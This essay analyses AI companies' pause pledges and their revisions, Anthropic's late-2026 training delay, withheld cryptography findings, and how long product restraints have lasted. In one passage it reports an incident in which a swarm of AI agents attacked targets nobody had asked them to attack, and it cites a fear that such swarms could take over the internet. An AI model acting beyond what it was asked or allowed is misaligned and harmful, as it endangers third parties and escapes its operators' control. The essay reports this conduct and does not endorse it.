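Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview after seeing what the model could do. Since 2023, AI companies have also promised that if a future model crosses a danger threshold and they lack adequate safeguards, they will not release it, and in some cases will stop developing it. Anthropic made the best-known of these promises in September 2023 and, 889 days later, dropped its pledge to pause, partly because of competition. Although it no longer had this pledge, it delayed training its next model in November 2026.

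### How a pause rule works

Under these commitments, a company names a danger, sets a threshold for it, and tests its models against that threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place, such as filters on the model's answers and protection against theft of its weights. If they are missing, the company halts release or training until they are ready.

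The tests have to come early, because further training can push a model past the threshold before anyone checks. Anthropic's first policy required new tests whenever a model's effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with gains in efficiency, had grown fourfold. It also called for a buffer, which was meant to ensure that a model that barely passed would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous and would be tested again before then.

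Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support it, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company also admitted then that its tests in one field had not been designed to provide the buffer, and that other tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk.

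A developer doesn't have to pause when a model crosses a threshold if the safeguards are ready. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its biological threshold, so it released the model with stronger protections. Eight days earlier, it had removed the requirement to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders from its security standard. Anthropic reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to misuse the model by getting past its filters than by obtaining stolen weights. That may be right, but the standard did not bind Anthropic tightly, since the company could rewrite it the week before applying it.

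### The promises and their revisions

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, a few days before a summit in Seoul where 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. Meta published its framework in February 2025.

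| Framework | If safeguards are inadequate | What it says about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training and release | Might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause training and release | Might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Promises a delay only in certain competitive situations | Makes the promise depend on rivals' progress and safeguards |
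| OpenAI, December 2023 | No release at "High" risk, no further development at "Critical" | No clause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release at "High", and a halt to development at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | May put release or development on hold | Its measures may protect society only if other developers take similar ones |
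| Meta, February 2025 | No release at "high" risk, no further development at "critical" | A risk is critical only if the model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe |

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasoned that its own safeguards would prevent less harm once a rival had made a careless release, which is close to the marginal-risk argument it used for gpt-oss four months later.

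Critics answered that the clause, like that argument, lets the least careful company set the standard. Staying above a rival's level is a weak condition if that level is very low. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, also complained that the company had quietly stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned versions of most models.

Meta's use of the word "uniquely" could have a similar effect without a separate clause, because once one developer has released a model that enables a given catastrophe, no later model uniquely enables it.

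OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, the company's highest threshold. It still planned to release the model broadly and at first limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI restricted one ability to vetted users, much as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and sold access to the rest of the model.

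### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the original promise as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

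Anthropic still plans to keep at least its existing protections against help with familiar biological and chemical weapons, whatever its rivals do. The change matters most for what it calls highly capable models. These could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress. For such models, Anthropic promises to delay development and release as needed in two situations:

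- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

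The promise does not cover a close race against a careless rival, when competition would be most likely to weaken restraint. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Amodei estimated in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have the lead that the first condition requires. The second condition would not be met if even one relevant competitor had weak safeguards.

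Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Careful developers who stopped while others continued would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who had told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow development alone without regulators. In a statement carried by the Indian news site Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

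Dangerous capabilities had also become harder to measure, which makes a pause rule with a sharp threshold harder to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on what others did, it could have said so in the policy.

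It had partly done so in October 2024, with the clause about lowering its safeguards. But until 2026 Anthropic would normally have had to halt unless it had a reason to continue. Under the new version, it has to halt only in the listed situations. The critics are right that this is a large change. Anthropic's argument about careless rivals is also reasonable, but the company knew in 2023 that it would have rivals, and a promise to pause is most useful when a company has strong reasons not to.

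In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It now publishes reports on its models' risks, seeks outside reviews of them, and sets public safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". These measures help outsiders judge whether Anthropic should pause, but do not require it to.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

While Anthropic was loosening its own promise, its chief executive, Amodei, was asking governments for binding rules. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the US government power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build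 tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. In 2023, Amodei had thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026, Amodei thought an extra year or two of alignment research, which aims to make models behave as people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

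The essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. In October it set 15 January 2027 as the date for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

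### The announcements of 30 November 2026

Amodei went further in a second essay, announcing three limits on Anthropic's own work.

| Limit | Length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in pretraining the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Enough progress on safety and security |
| Pause in general release of new frontier models | No date given | Misuse filters that meet Anthropic's standard |
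| Wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days for each model, as an experiment | The 14 days pass |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic had recently decided to require better alignment and better weight security before training its next generation of models. Anthropic paused release of its latest frontier model because it had found its misuse filters "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring.

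The release pause is a familiar kind of product delay, while the training delay holds back a model that does not exist yet. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, its staff and partners could still use it, and a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. If Anthropic doesn't train a model, nobody can use or steal it, and that includes Anthropic's own use. The 14-day wait also limits what Anthropic can do with its own models, whether or not it has released them.

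A training delay is also harder for outsiders to check, because no customers are waiting for a product they have already seen. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining a group of models and now needed its computers for the later stages of training. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers to safety work, which would be a lot of staff to reassign just to fake a pause. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could probably settle the question.

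Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. But the September essay had named OpenAI's incident as a reason to slow down, so that incident probably influenced Anthropic. The link to Anthropic's written policy is less clear. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before going public. Amodei, however, presented the higher standard for training as a recent decision.

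The delay did not alarm investors. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, were up roughly 7% in early trading and 15.9% by the close, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Nolan reported that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, so the pause may not account for the whole rise.

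### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. Lifland (2026) explained in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group used its computer model of AI progress, in which AI increasingly automates AI research. The forecasters delayed one pretraining run but let other research and development continue, so researchers could keep improving their methods with existing models and make up much of the lost time. Lifland thought the estimate was probably slightly too low.

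The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it as progress accelerated. Lifland's median estimates were that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI's ability to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei had proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. The group estimated that this would delay the same two milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively, if it started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model.

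Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate when AI would become superintelligent, or far more capable than people. They found that a 14-day wait would delay this by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Even 126 days is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September.

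All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI will speed up its own development. They also measure only the delay to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic wanted the six weeks partly to protect its weights from theft, and better security could be worth having even if the capabilities arrive only two days later.

Other critics wanted Anthropic to stop altogether. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that the 14-day waits would delay an AI nobody could stop by only 84 days, assuming that it was six model generations away and that all progress ceased during each wait. Häggström argued that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. The AI Futures Project preferred to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If the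 talks failed, it favored resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Amodei rejects a full stop because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and because careful development could make the risks very small. Amodei also hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's example. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety, and that it could set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field and that Anthropic's example would have some effect if it were behind, but thinks the example works better when Anthropic leads. The November delay will be a small test of this, since other companies can now match it or use the time to catch up.

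### The withheld attacks on cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, with help from unreleased models they were testing. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines" (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

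Anthropic had previously published cryptographic attacks when they posed little practical danger. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks Mythos Preview had found on a proposed digital signature system and on a simplified version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on encryption standards built to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. The December findings concerned cryptography that people rely on, although the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public.

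As with Project Glasswing, the case for secrecy is that defenders need time. However, fixing a flaw in the mathematics requires everyone who uses the affected method to replace it, rather than correcting one program. The replacements are the newer standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics and which the companies said the weaknesses do not affect. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

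The two companies can cut off a customer's access to a product, but they cannot stop someone else from finding the same weakness. Both found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, and they acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". The announcement may also help rivals a little by telling them there is something to find. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had already advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk. A vaguer warning would have given attackers fewer clues, but might not have persuaded anyone to hurry.

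Commercial motives explain this secrecy less well than they explain most withheld products. Neither company could openly sell a way to break the internet's security, and because both kept quiet, neither gained an advantage over the other. They set no date or condition for publishing the methods, and without the discovery dates, outsiders cannot tell how long the methods had already been secret. The companies also did not act entirely on their own. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that they had consulted the US government on "what to disclose and when", and that the White House promoted their statement the same day.

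## How long the restraints lasted and what the longer ones share

In a sample of eight restraints, the estimated median length is 298 days, but dropping one disputed case raises it to 1,008. Most of the longest restraints cost the company little revenue and dealt with a danger that no filter could remove without spoiling the product. Competition ended restraints mainly when a rival was winning ordinary customers. Visible harm often led companies to impose limits but did not reliably keep them in place.

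### Every case in one table

The days below run from the announcement to general availability, or to 6 December 2026 for ongoing cases. If the date of general availability is unclear, they run to the first relaxation and are marked "first". A plus sign marks a minimum. The table leaves out written promises to pause, because developers withhold nothing under them until a model crosses a threshold.

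| Restraint | Announced | First relaxation | General availability | Days | Substitute at the end, or now | Reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: gpt-oss, second delay | 11 Jul 2025 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2025 | 25 | Yes, DeepSeek and Kimi | Further safety tests |
| Anthropic: Mythos-class model | 7 Apr 2026 | 2 Jun 2026 | 9 Jun 2026 | 63 | Roughly, GPT-5.5 | New safeguards |
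| OpenAI: sharing realistic faces | 6 Apr 2022 | 21 Jun 2022 | 21 Jun 2022 | 76 | Unclear | New blocks on real faces |
| OpenAI: face uploads to DALL-E 2 | 21 Jun 2022 | 19 Sep 2022 | 19 Sep 2022 | 90 | Yes, Stable Diffusion | Better filters, user requests |
| Google: MusicLM | 26 Jan 2023 | 10 May 2023 | Unclear | 104 (first) | Yes, Riffusion and Mubert | Unclear |
| Google: people in Gemini images | 22 Feb 2024 | 28 Aug 2024 | Unclear | 188 (first) | Yes, DALL-E 3 | Technical fixes |
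| OpenAI: GPT-4 image input | 14 Mar 2023 | By July 2023 | 25 Sep 2023 | 195 | Yes, Bard | New safeguards |
| OpenAI: full GPT-2 | 14 Feb 2019 | May 2019 | 5 Nov 2019 | 264 | Yes, OpenGPT-2 | Small added risk, no strong evidence of misuse |
| OpenAI: Sora | 15 Feb 2024 | 9 Dec 2024 | 9 Dec 2024 | 298 | Yes, Kling and Runway | Time for society to develop norms |
| Anthropic: first Claude | Never; trained spring 2022 | March 2023 | Unclear | About 270–360 (first) | Yes, ChatGPT | Rivals had narrowed its lead |
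| OpenAI: photographs of people in Sora | 9 Dec 2024 | By 23 Mar 2026 | By 23 Mar 2026 | At most 469 | Unclear | Stricter filters, consent declaration |
| OpenAI: GPT-3 waiting list | 11 Jun 2020 | Gradual | 18 Nov 2021 | 525 | Unclear | Better safeguards |
| Google: Imagen | 23 May 2022 | Nov 2022 | 1 Feb 2024, as Imagen 2 | 619 | Yes, DALL-E 3 | Unclear |
| Google: LaMDA | 18 May 2021 | 25 Aug 2022 | 10 May 2023, as Bard | 722 | Yes, ChatGPT | Better training, by a later account |
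| OpenAI: pictures of public figures | 21 Jun 2022 | 25 Mar 2025 | 25 Mar 2025 | 1,008 | Yes, Stable Diffusion and Grok | More precise controls, room for satire |
| OpenAI: language-model weights | 11 Jun 2020 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2025 | 1,881 | Yes, DeepSeek | Small added risk |
| OpenAI: Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora | 16 Oct 2025 | None known | Product closed | 192+ | Unclear | – |
| OpenAI: living public figures in Sora | 9 Dec 2024 | None known | Product closed | 503+ | Unclear | – |
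| Anthropic and OpenAI: attacks on cryptography | 5 Dec 2026 | None | Ongoing | 1+ | None known | – |
| Anthropic: new frontier models | 30 Nov 2026 | None | Ongoing | 6+ | Unclear | – |
| Anthropic: Mythos biology | 9 Jun 2026 | By Nov 2026 | Ongoing | 180+ | Unclear | Vetting of researchers |
| Anthropic: Mythos hacking | 7 Apr 2026 | 2 Jun 2026 | Ongoing | 243+ | To vetted users only | More defenders need it |
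| ByteDance: real faces in Seedance | 9 Feb 2026 | None known | Probably ongoing | 300+ | Unclear | – |
| xAI: revealing edits of real people | 14 Jan 2026 | None known | Probably ongoing | 326+ | Unclear | – |
| OpenAI: voice cloning | 29 Mar 2024 | 15 Dec 2025 | Ongoing | 982+ | Yes, ElevenLabs and xAI | Unclear |
| OpenAI: naming people in photographs | 25 Sep 2023 | Unclear | Unclear | 1,168 if ongoing | Yes, PimEyes | – |
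| Meta: Voicebox | June 2023 | None known | Superseded | About 1,270+ | Yes, ElevenLabs | – |
| Microsoft: VALL-E | Jan 2023 | None known | Superseded | About 1,420+ | Yes, ElevenLabs | – |
| Google: Parti | 22 Jun 2022 | None known | Superseded | 1,628+ | Yes, many | – |
| Meta: naming people in photographs | 2 Nov 2021 | None known | Ongoing | 1,860+ | Yes, PimEyes | – |
| Microsoft: face recognition for US police | 11 Jun 2020 | None known | Probably ongoing | 2,369+ | Yes, Clearview | – |
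| Amazon: face comparison for police | 10 Jun 2020 | Disputed | Ongoing | 2,370+ | Yes, Clearview | – |
| IBM: general face recognition | 8 Jun 2020 | 28 Jun 2023, disputed | Probably ongoing | 2,372+ | Yes, many | IBM denies any change |
| Google: face recognition for developers | 13 Dec 2018 | None known | Probably ongoing | 2,915+ | Yes, Amazon | – |
| Google: face search | 31 May 2011 | None known | Probably ongoing | 5,668+ | Yes, PimEyes | – |

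A single duration can obscure how much a restraint loosened over time. Anthropic widened access to Mythos's hacking ability three times without opening it to everyone. Otto reported in CyberScoop that it added about 150 organisations on 2 June, hours before President Trump signed an order on AI security. On 21 August it made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, a product for finding and fixing flaws, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The larger programme for vetted security teams followed in October.

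Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5, a model anyone can use, scored 67.6% on the multi-step hacking test CyScenarioBench with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Anthropic therefore now has to block hacking in its ordinary products too.

### Estimating a typical length

Among eight of the better-documented cases, five restraints have ended, after 63, 90, 264, 298 and 1,008 days, an average of 345 days. This average understates the typical length because it leaves out restraints still in force, such as Amazon's police moratorium, which has already lasted almost seven times that long. Treating the three ongoing cases as if they had ended on 6 December raises the average to 665 days, which is still too low because all three will last longer.

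The Kaplan–Meier estimate avoids this problem. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It starts with a surviving share of 1 and, each time a case ends, multiplies that share by

1 − (endings that day ÷ cases still running just before).

The calculation includes each ongoing case up to its present length and excludes it after that. Mythos's hacking ability drops out at 243 days, OpenAI's voice cloning at 982 and Amazon's moratorium at 2,370.

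| Day | Restraint that ended | Still running just before | Multiply by | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | Mythos-class general use | 8 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 90 | DALL-E face uploads | 7 | 6/7 | 0.75 |
| 264 | Full GPT-2 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.60 |
| 298 | Sora | 4 | 3/4 | 0.45 |
| 1,008 | Pictures of public figures | 2 | 1/2 | 0.225 |

The estimated median duration is 298 days, when the surviving share first falls below one half. The method cannot estimate how long the remaining 22.5% would last, because only Amazon's moratorium is left after day 1,008.

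The start dates of the two DALL-E limits are debatable. Counted from DALL-E 2's launch on 6 April 2022, they would be 166 and 1,084 days long, but the cases would still end in the same order and every surviving share would stay the same. If the Mythos-class restraint ended on 1 July, when Fable 5 came back after the government's export controls, instead of 9 June, it would have lasted 85 days and would still be the first to end.

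### How much one case can change

Other decisions affect the median much more. Cost, rather than safety, may explain much of Sora's delay. If we exclude Sora for that reason, seven cases remain. An estimated 54% of restraints then last longer than GPT-2's did, so the median rises from 298 days to 1,008.

Amazon's moratorium is disputed in a different way. By 26 June 2020, 16 days after announcing it, Amazon had published terms that limited the moratorium to criminal investigations. If the restraint ended then, the median falls to 264 days and no restraint lasted past day 1,008. If it ended with the FBI's use of Rekognition, revealed in January 2024, the median stays at 298 days, because the moratorium still outlasted all the others. The evidence that Amazon relaxed the moratorium is weak, so it is best described as "ongoing".

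The choice of cases matters just as much. Adding three long-running limits on facial recognition (Google's face search, Microsoft's police ban and Meta's shutdown) raises the median to 1,008 days. Adding MusicLM, Gemini's pictures of people and GPT-4's image input instead lowers it to 264 days. All six belong in the sample as much as the original eight do.

Even if the eight cases were a random sample, they would prove little. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to calculate a margin of error for a Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives a 95% range of roughly 8% to 82% for the share of restraints lasting past day 298. The 95% range for the median duration starts at 90 days and has no upper limit. Both ranges assume that the cases are independent, but five of the eight come from OpenAI and two from a single Anthropic model. The method also assumes that a restraint announced in 2026 is as likely to end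 at a given age as one announced in 2019, which is doubtful when rivals catch up at a different pace. The estimate is good evidence that averaging only the finished cases is misleading, but it is a poor basis for predicting how long the next restraint will last.

### Does a rival's product end restraint?

Several companies relaxed their limits soon after a substitute appeared, as expected if competition ends restraint. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022, according to *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022), and OpenAI allowed face uploads 28 days later. Anthropic opened Claude to users 104 days after ChatGPT's launch, and Google opened Bard after 111 days. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model 75 days after the Brown students published their copy, and released Sora about five months after Kling became available worldwide.

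These gaps are less reliable than they look. OpenAI had already announced its plan to release GPT-2 two days before the Brown model came out. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had since released larger models, but said it had kept to its plan in order to give researchers a test case of a complete staged release. The gap also depends on which product counts as the substitute. Google opened Bard 488 days after OpenAI dropped GPT-3's waiting list, if that is the starting point. Choosing whichever rival launched just before the limit ended makes competition look more powerful than it was.

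The two DALL-E limits are a cleaner test because they involve the same company and the same substitute. OpenAI lifted the block on face uploads within four weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, but lifted the block on public figures only after 946 days. A substitute alone therefore cannot explain the timing, and customer demand probably explains the difference.

Voice cloning and facial recognition are stronger evidence against the simple theory that competition ends restraint. ElevenLabs was already selling voice cloning when OpenAI announced its limit, and police could use Clearview throughout the 2,370 days that Amazon's limit has lasted, yet neither limit has ended. But both companies knew about these rivals when they announced their limits, so they had already decided to accept that competition. A new rival that took their customers might still change their minds, as ChatGPT changed Google's.

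Anthropic's limit on access to Mythos's hacking ability has not yet been put to this test, because OpenAI also vets the users of its strongest hacking model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release them without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. That period runs from early December 2026 to early June 2027, so the limit's 243 days so far are weak evidence of whether Anthropic would keep it once anyone could get the same ability elsewhere.

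### Does visible danger keep limits in place?

The best evidence for this theory is how quickly companies added limits after a scandal. Google, xAI and OpenAI each acted within weeks of people sharing embarrassing or abusive pictures and videos. ByteDance moved even faster after a reviewer showed what its model could do with his face. But a company can add a limit quickly and drop it later. Google began letting users generate pictures of people again after 188 days, and OpenAI's block on Martin Luther King Jr. ended only because Sora itself ended. The limits xAI and ByteDance imposed are less than a year old.

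Amazon's moratorium fits the theory fairly well. When Amazon extended it in May 2021, Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU said that police use of the technology posed the same threats as a year before and had already led to the false arrests of several Black men, according to the ACLU of Washington. Associated Press' *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition* reported that Amazon's workers were also pressing it and other companies to stop selling the technology to police. Amazon gave no reason for the extension, so outsiders cannot tell how much this pressure mattered. IBM faced the same protests, but in June 2023 it began a contract for a British government platform that would offer facial recognition to police and immigration officials.

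Face uploads count against the theory. OpenAI allowed them when fake nude pictures of celebrities made with Stable Diffusion were already in the news.

In the hacking case, Anthropic imposed a strict limit before anyone had identified a victim, based on test results and an estimate of the possible harm. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that a major attack on most of the programme's partners could affect more than 100 million people. A convincing demonstration can therefore lead a developer to restrict a model, as a scandal can. However, Anthropic released a model of the same class after 63 days. The demonstration was no less convincing by then, but Anthropic now thought it could block the dangerous requests.

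### What the longer restraints have in common

Legal liability, the revenue a company gives up, identifiable victims, and the possibility of replacing the ban with a safeguard could also help explain why some restraints lasted longer. The ratings below are rough judgments based on the evidence in each case.

| Restraint | Days | Legal risk in lifting it | Revenue given up | Known victims | Could a safeguard replace it? |
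|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class general use | 63 | Low | High | None | Yes, filters |
| DALL-E face uploads | 90 | Moderate | Moderate | Yes, of a rival's model | Yes, filters and a consent rule |
| Full GPT-2 | 264 | Low | Little | None | No |
| Sora | 298 | Moderate | Low while it cost so much to run | None | Partly |
| Pictures of public figures | 1,008 | Moderate | Low | Yes, of rivals' models | Partly |
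| Mythos hacking | 243+ | Unclear | Moderate | None | Only vetting so far |
| OpenAI's voice cloning | 982+ | Moderate | Low | Yes, of other systems | Partly, a speaker check |
| Meta's face naming | 1,860+ | High | Low before smart glasses | None known | No |
| Amazon's police moratorium | 2,370+ | Low | Low | Yes, of other systems | No |

Legal liability explains Meta's restraint better than Amazon's. AWS's *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms* (2024) list Illinois's biometric privacy law among the rules that may apply to Rekognition customers. That law covers businesses but exempts contractors working for state and local government. Fear of lawsuits under it would give Amazon more reason to withhold face comparison from businesses than from police departments, yet Amazon still sells it to businesses and withholds it from police.

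Revenue is a better guide to how long a restraint lasted. Amazon gave up little by refusing police departments, as did Meta by refusing automatic photo tags and OpenAI by refusing fake pictures of politicians. Withholding a Mythos-class model was expensive by comparison. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 changed a 50-million-line program for the payments company Stripe in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. The longest finished case in the full table, OpenAI's private language-model weights, also fits, because keeping the weights private protected the company's sales. Some of this reasoning may be circular, because outsiders seldom know what a withheld product would have earned and can easily call a market small because a company gave it up.

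The presence of identifiable victims does not distinguish the short restraints from the long ones, perhaps because many of the victims were harmed by products other than the one under restraint. OpenAI loosened its limits even though voice fraud and fake pictures had known victims.

More of the cases fit the explanation that a ban lasts until a safeguard can replace it. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022) reports that OpenAI credited "improvements in our safety system" when it allowed face uploads. At Sora's launch, OpenAI said it would let more users upload pictures of people as it refined its protections against deepfakes, and when it loosened the rule in 2026, it also made its filters stricter. Anthropic reported that it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards before releasing Fable 5, and that government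 researchers later agreed those safeguards were extremely strong.

Developers have no such substitute for a ban on the capabilities they have withheld longest. Software cannot tell from a photograph whether a police officer will treat a match as a lead or as proof. Meta's glasses would have to scan strangers before they could recognise a friend. A request to test a program for flaws can look the same from a defender or an attacker, so Anthropic checks who the customer is instead. It expects to loosen this limit eventually. It was releasing Fable 5 first "while we continue to work on the general cyber use cases", according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

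A company still decides for itself when a safeguard is good enough. Around 2 June, Otto reported that Anthropic would not release Mythos-class models to the public because safeguards against serious misuse were insufficient. Anthropic released one a week later. It can't have built the safeguards in a week, so it was probably close to finishing them, or Otto was repeating Anthropic's position from April. Either way, outsiders had little warning that the safeguards were about to be sufficient. Voice cloning is another problem for this explanation, because OpenAI and xAI use similar speaker checks but only xAI lets ordinary customers clone voices.

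Low revenue and the lack of a good safeguard together explain Amazon's moratorium and Meta's long refusal to name strangers better than either does alone. Amazon and Microsoft also said they would sell to police again if the government restricted how police used the technology, according to *Tech Giants Face Off With Police*. Congress has not passed such a law, so neither company has had to decide whether its own safeguards were sufficient.

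Some cases, such as GPT-2, fit none of the four explanations. GPT-2 had no known victims, posed little legal risk and was not a product OpenAI was selling, and the tools for detecting its text were too weak to replace the restriction. OpenAI withheld it partly for practice. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of handling high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating its own. A restraint meant as practice can end once the practice is done, even if the danger has not changed.

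The restraints on Parti, VALL-E and Voicebox are among the longer ones in the full table, but their length probably reflects how quickly AI models become obsolete more than how long companies hold back for safety.

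## What the record predicts for stronger restrictions

A stronger restriction requires a developer to give up more, lasts longer, or binds several developers at once. The clearest example is not training a model at all. AI companies have seldom tried this, so most of the evidence about how it would go comes from products they withheld. That evidence can support opposite forecasts.

### Why stronger limits might fail sooner

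The pessimistic argument has four steps:

1. The product restraints were cheap, because the company could usually sell everything else.
2. Even so, companies loosened most of them within about a year.
3. A costlier restriction puts a company under more pressure to loosen it.
4. Companies will therefore loosen stronger restrictions sooner.

Few people make all four steps of the argument, but several make some of them. Manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, doubted Anthropic's talk of pausing AI development because the same people had worried in 2019 about GPT-2, which "in hindsight seems quaint". The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, argued that companies can take burdensome precautions only while they have a lead: "If the leading AI companies paused now, the trailing companies would catch up." Fortune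 (2026) described the same pressure in September, when two leading companies were competing to seem the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left.

The claim that most restraints loosened within a year is doubtful. Of 35 product restraints since 2011, companies largely lifted 10 within a year, while 17 appear to have lasted longer. The other 8 are too recent to judge or have dates that are too uncertain. The estimated median falls within a year only if we count one disputed case.

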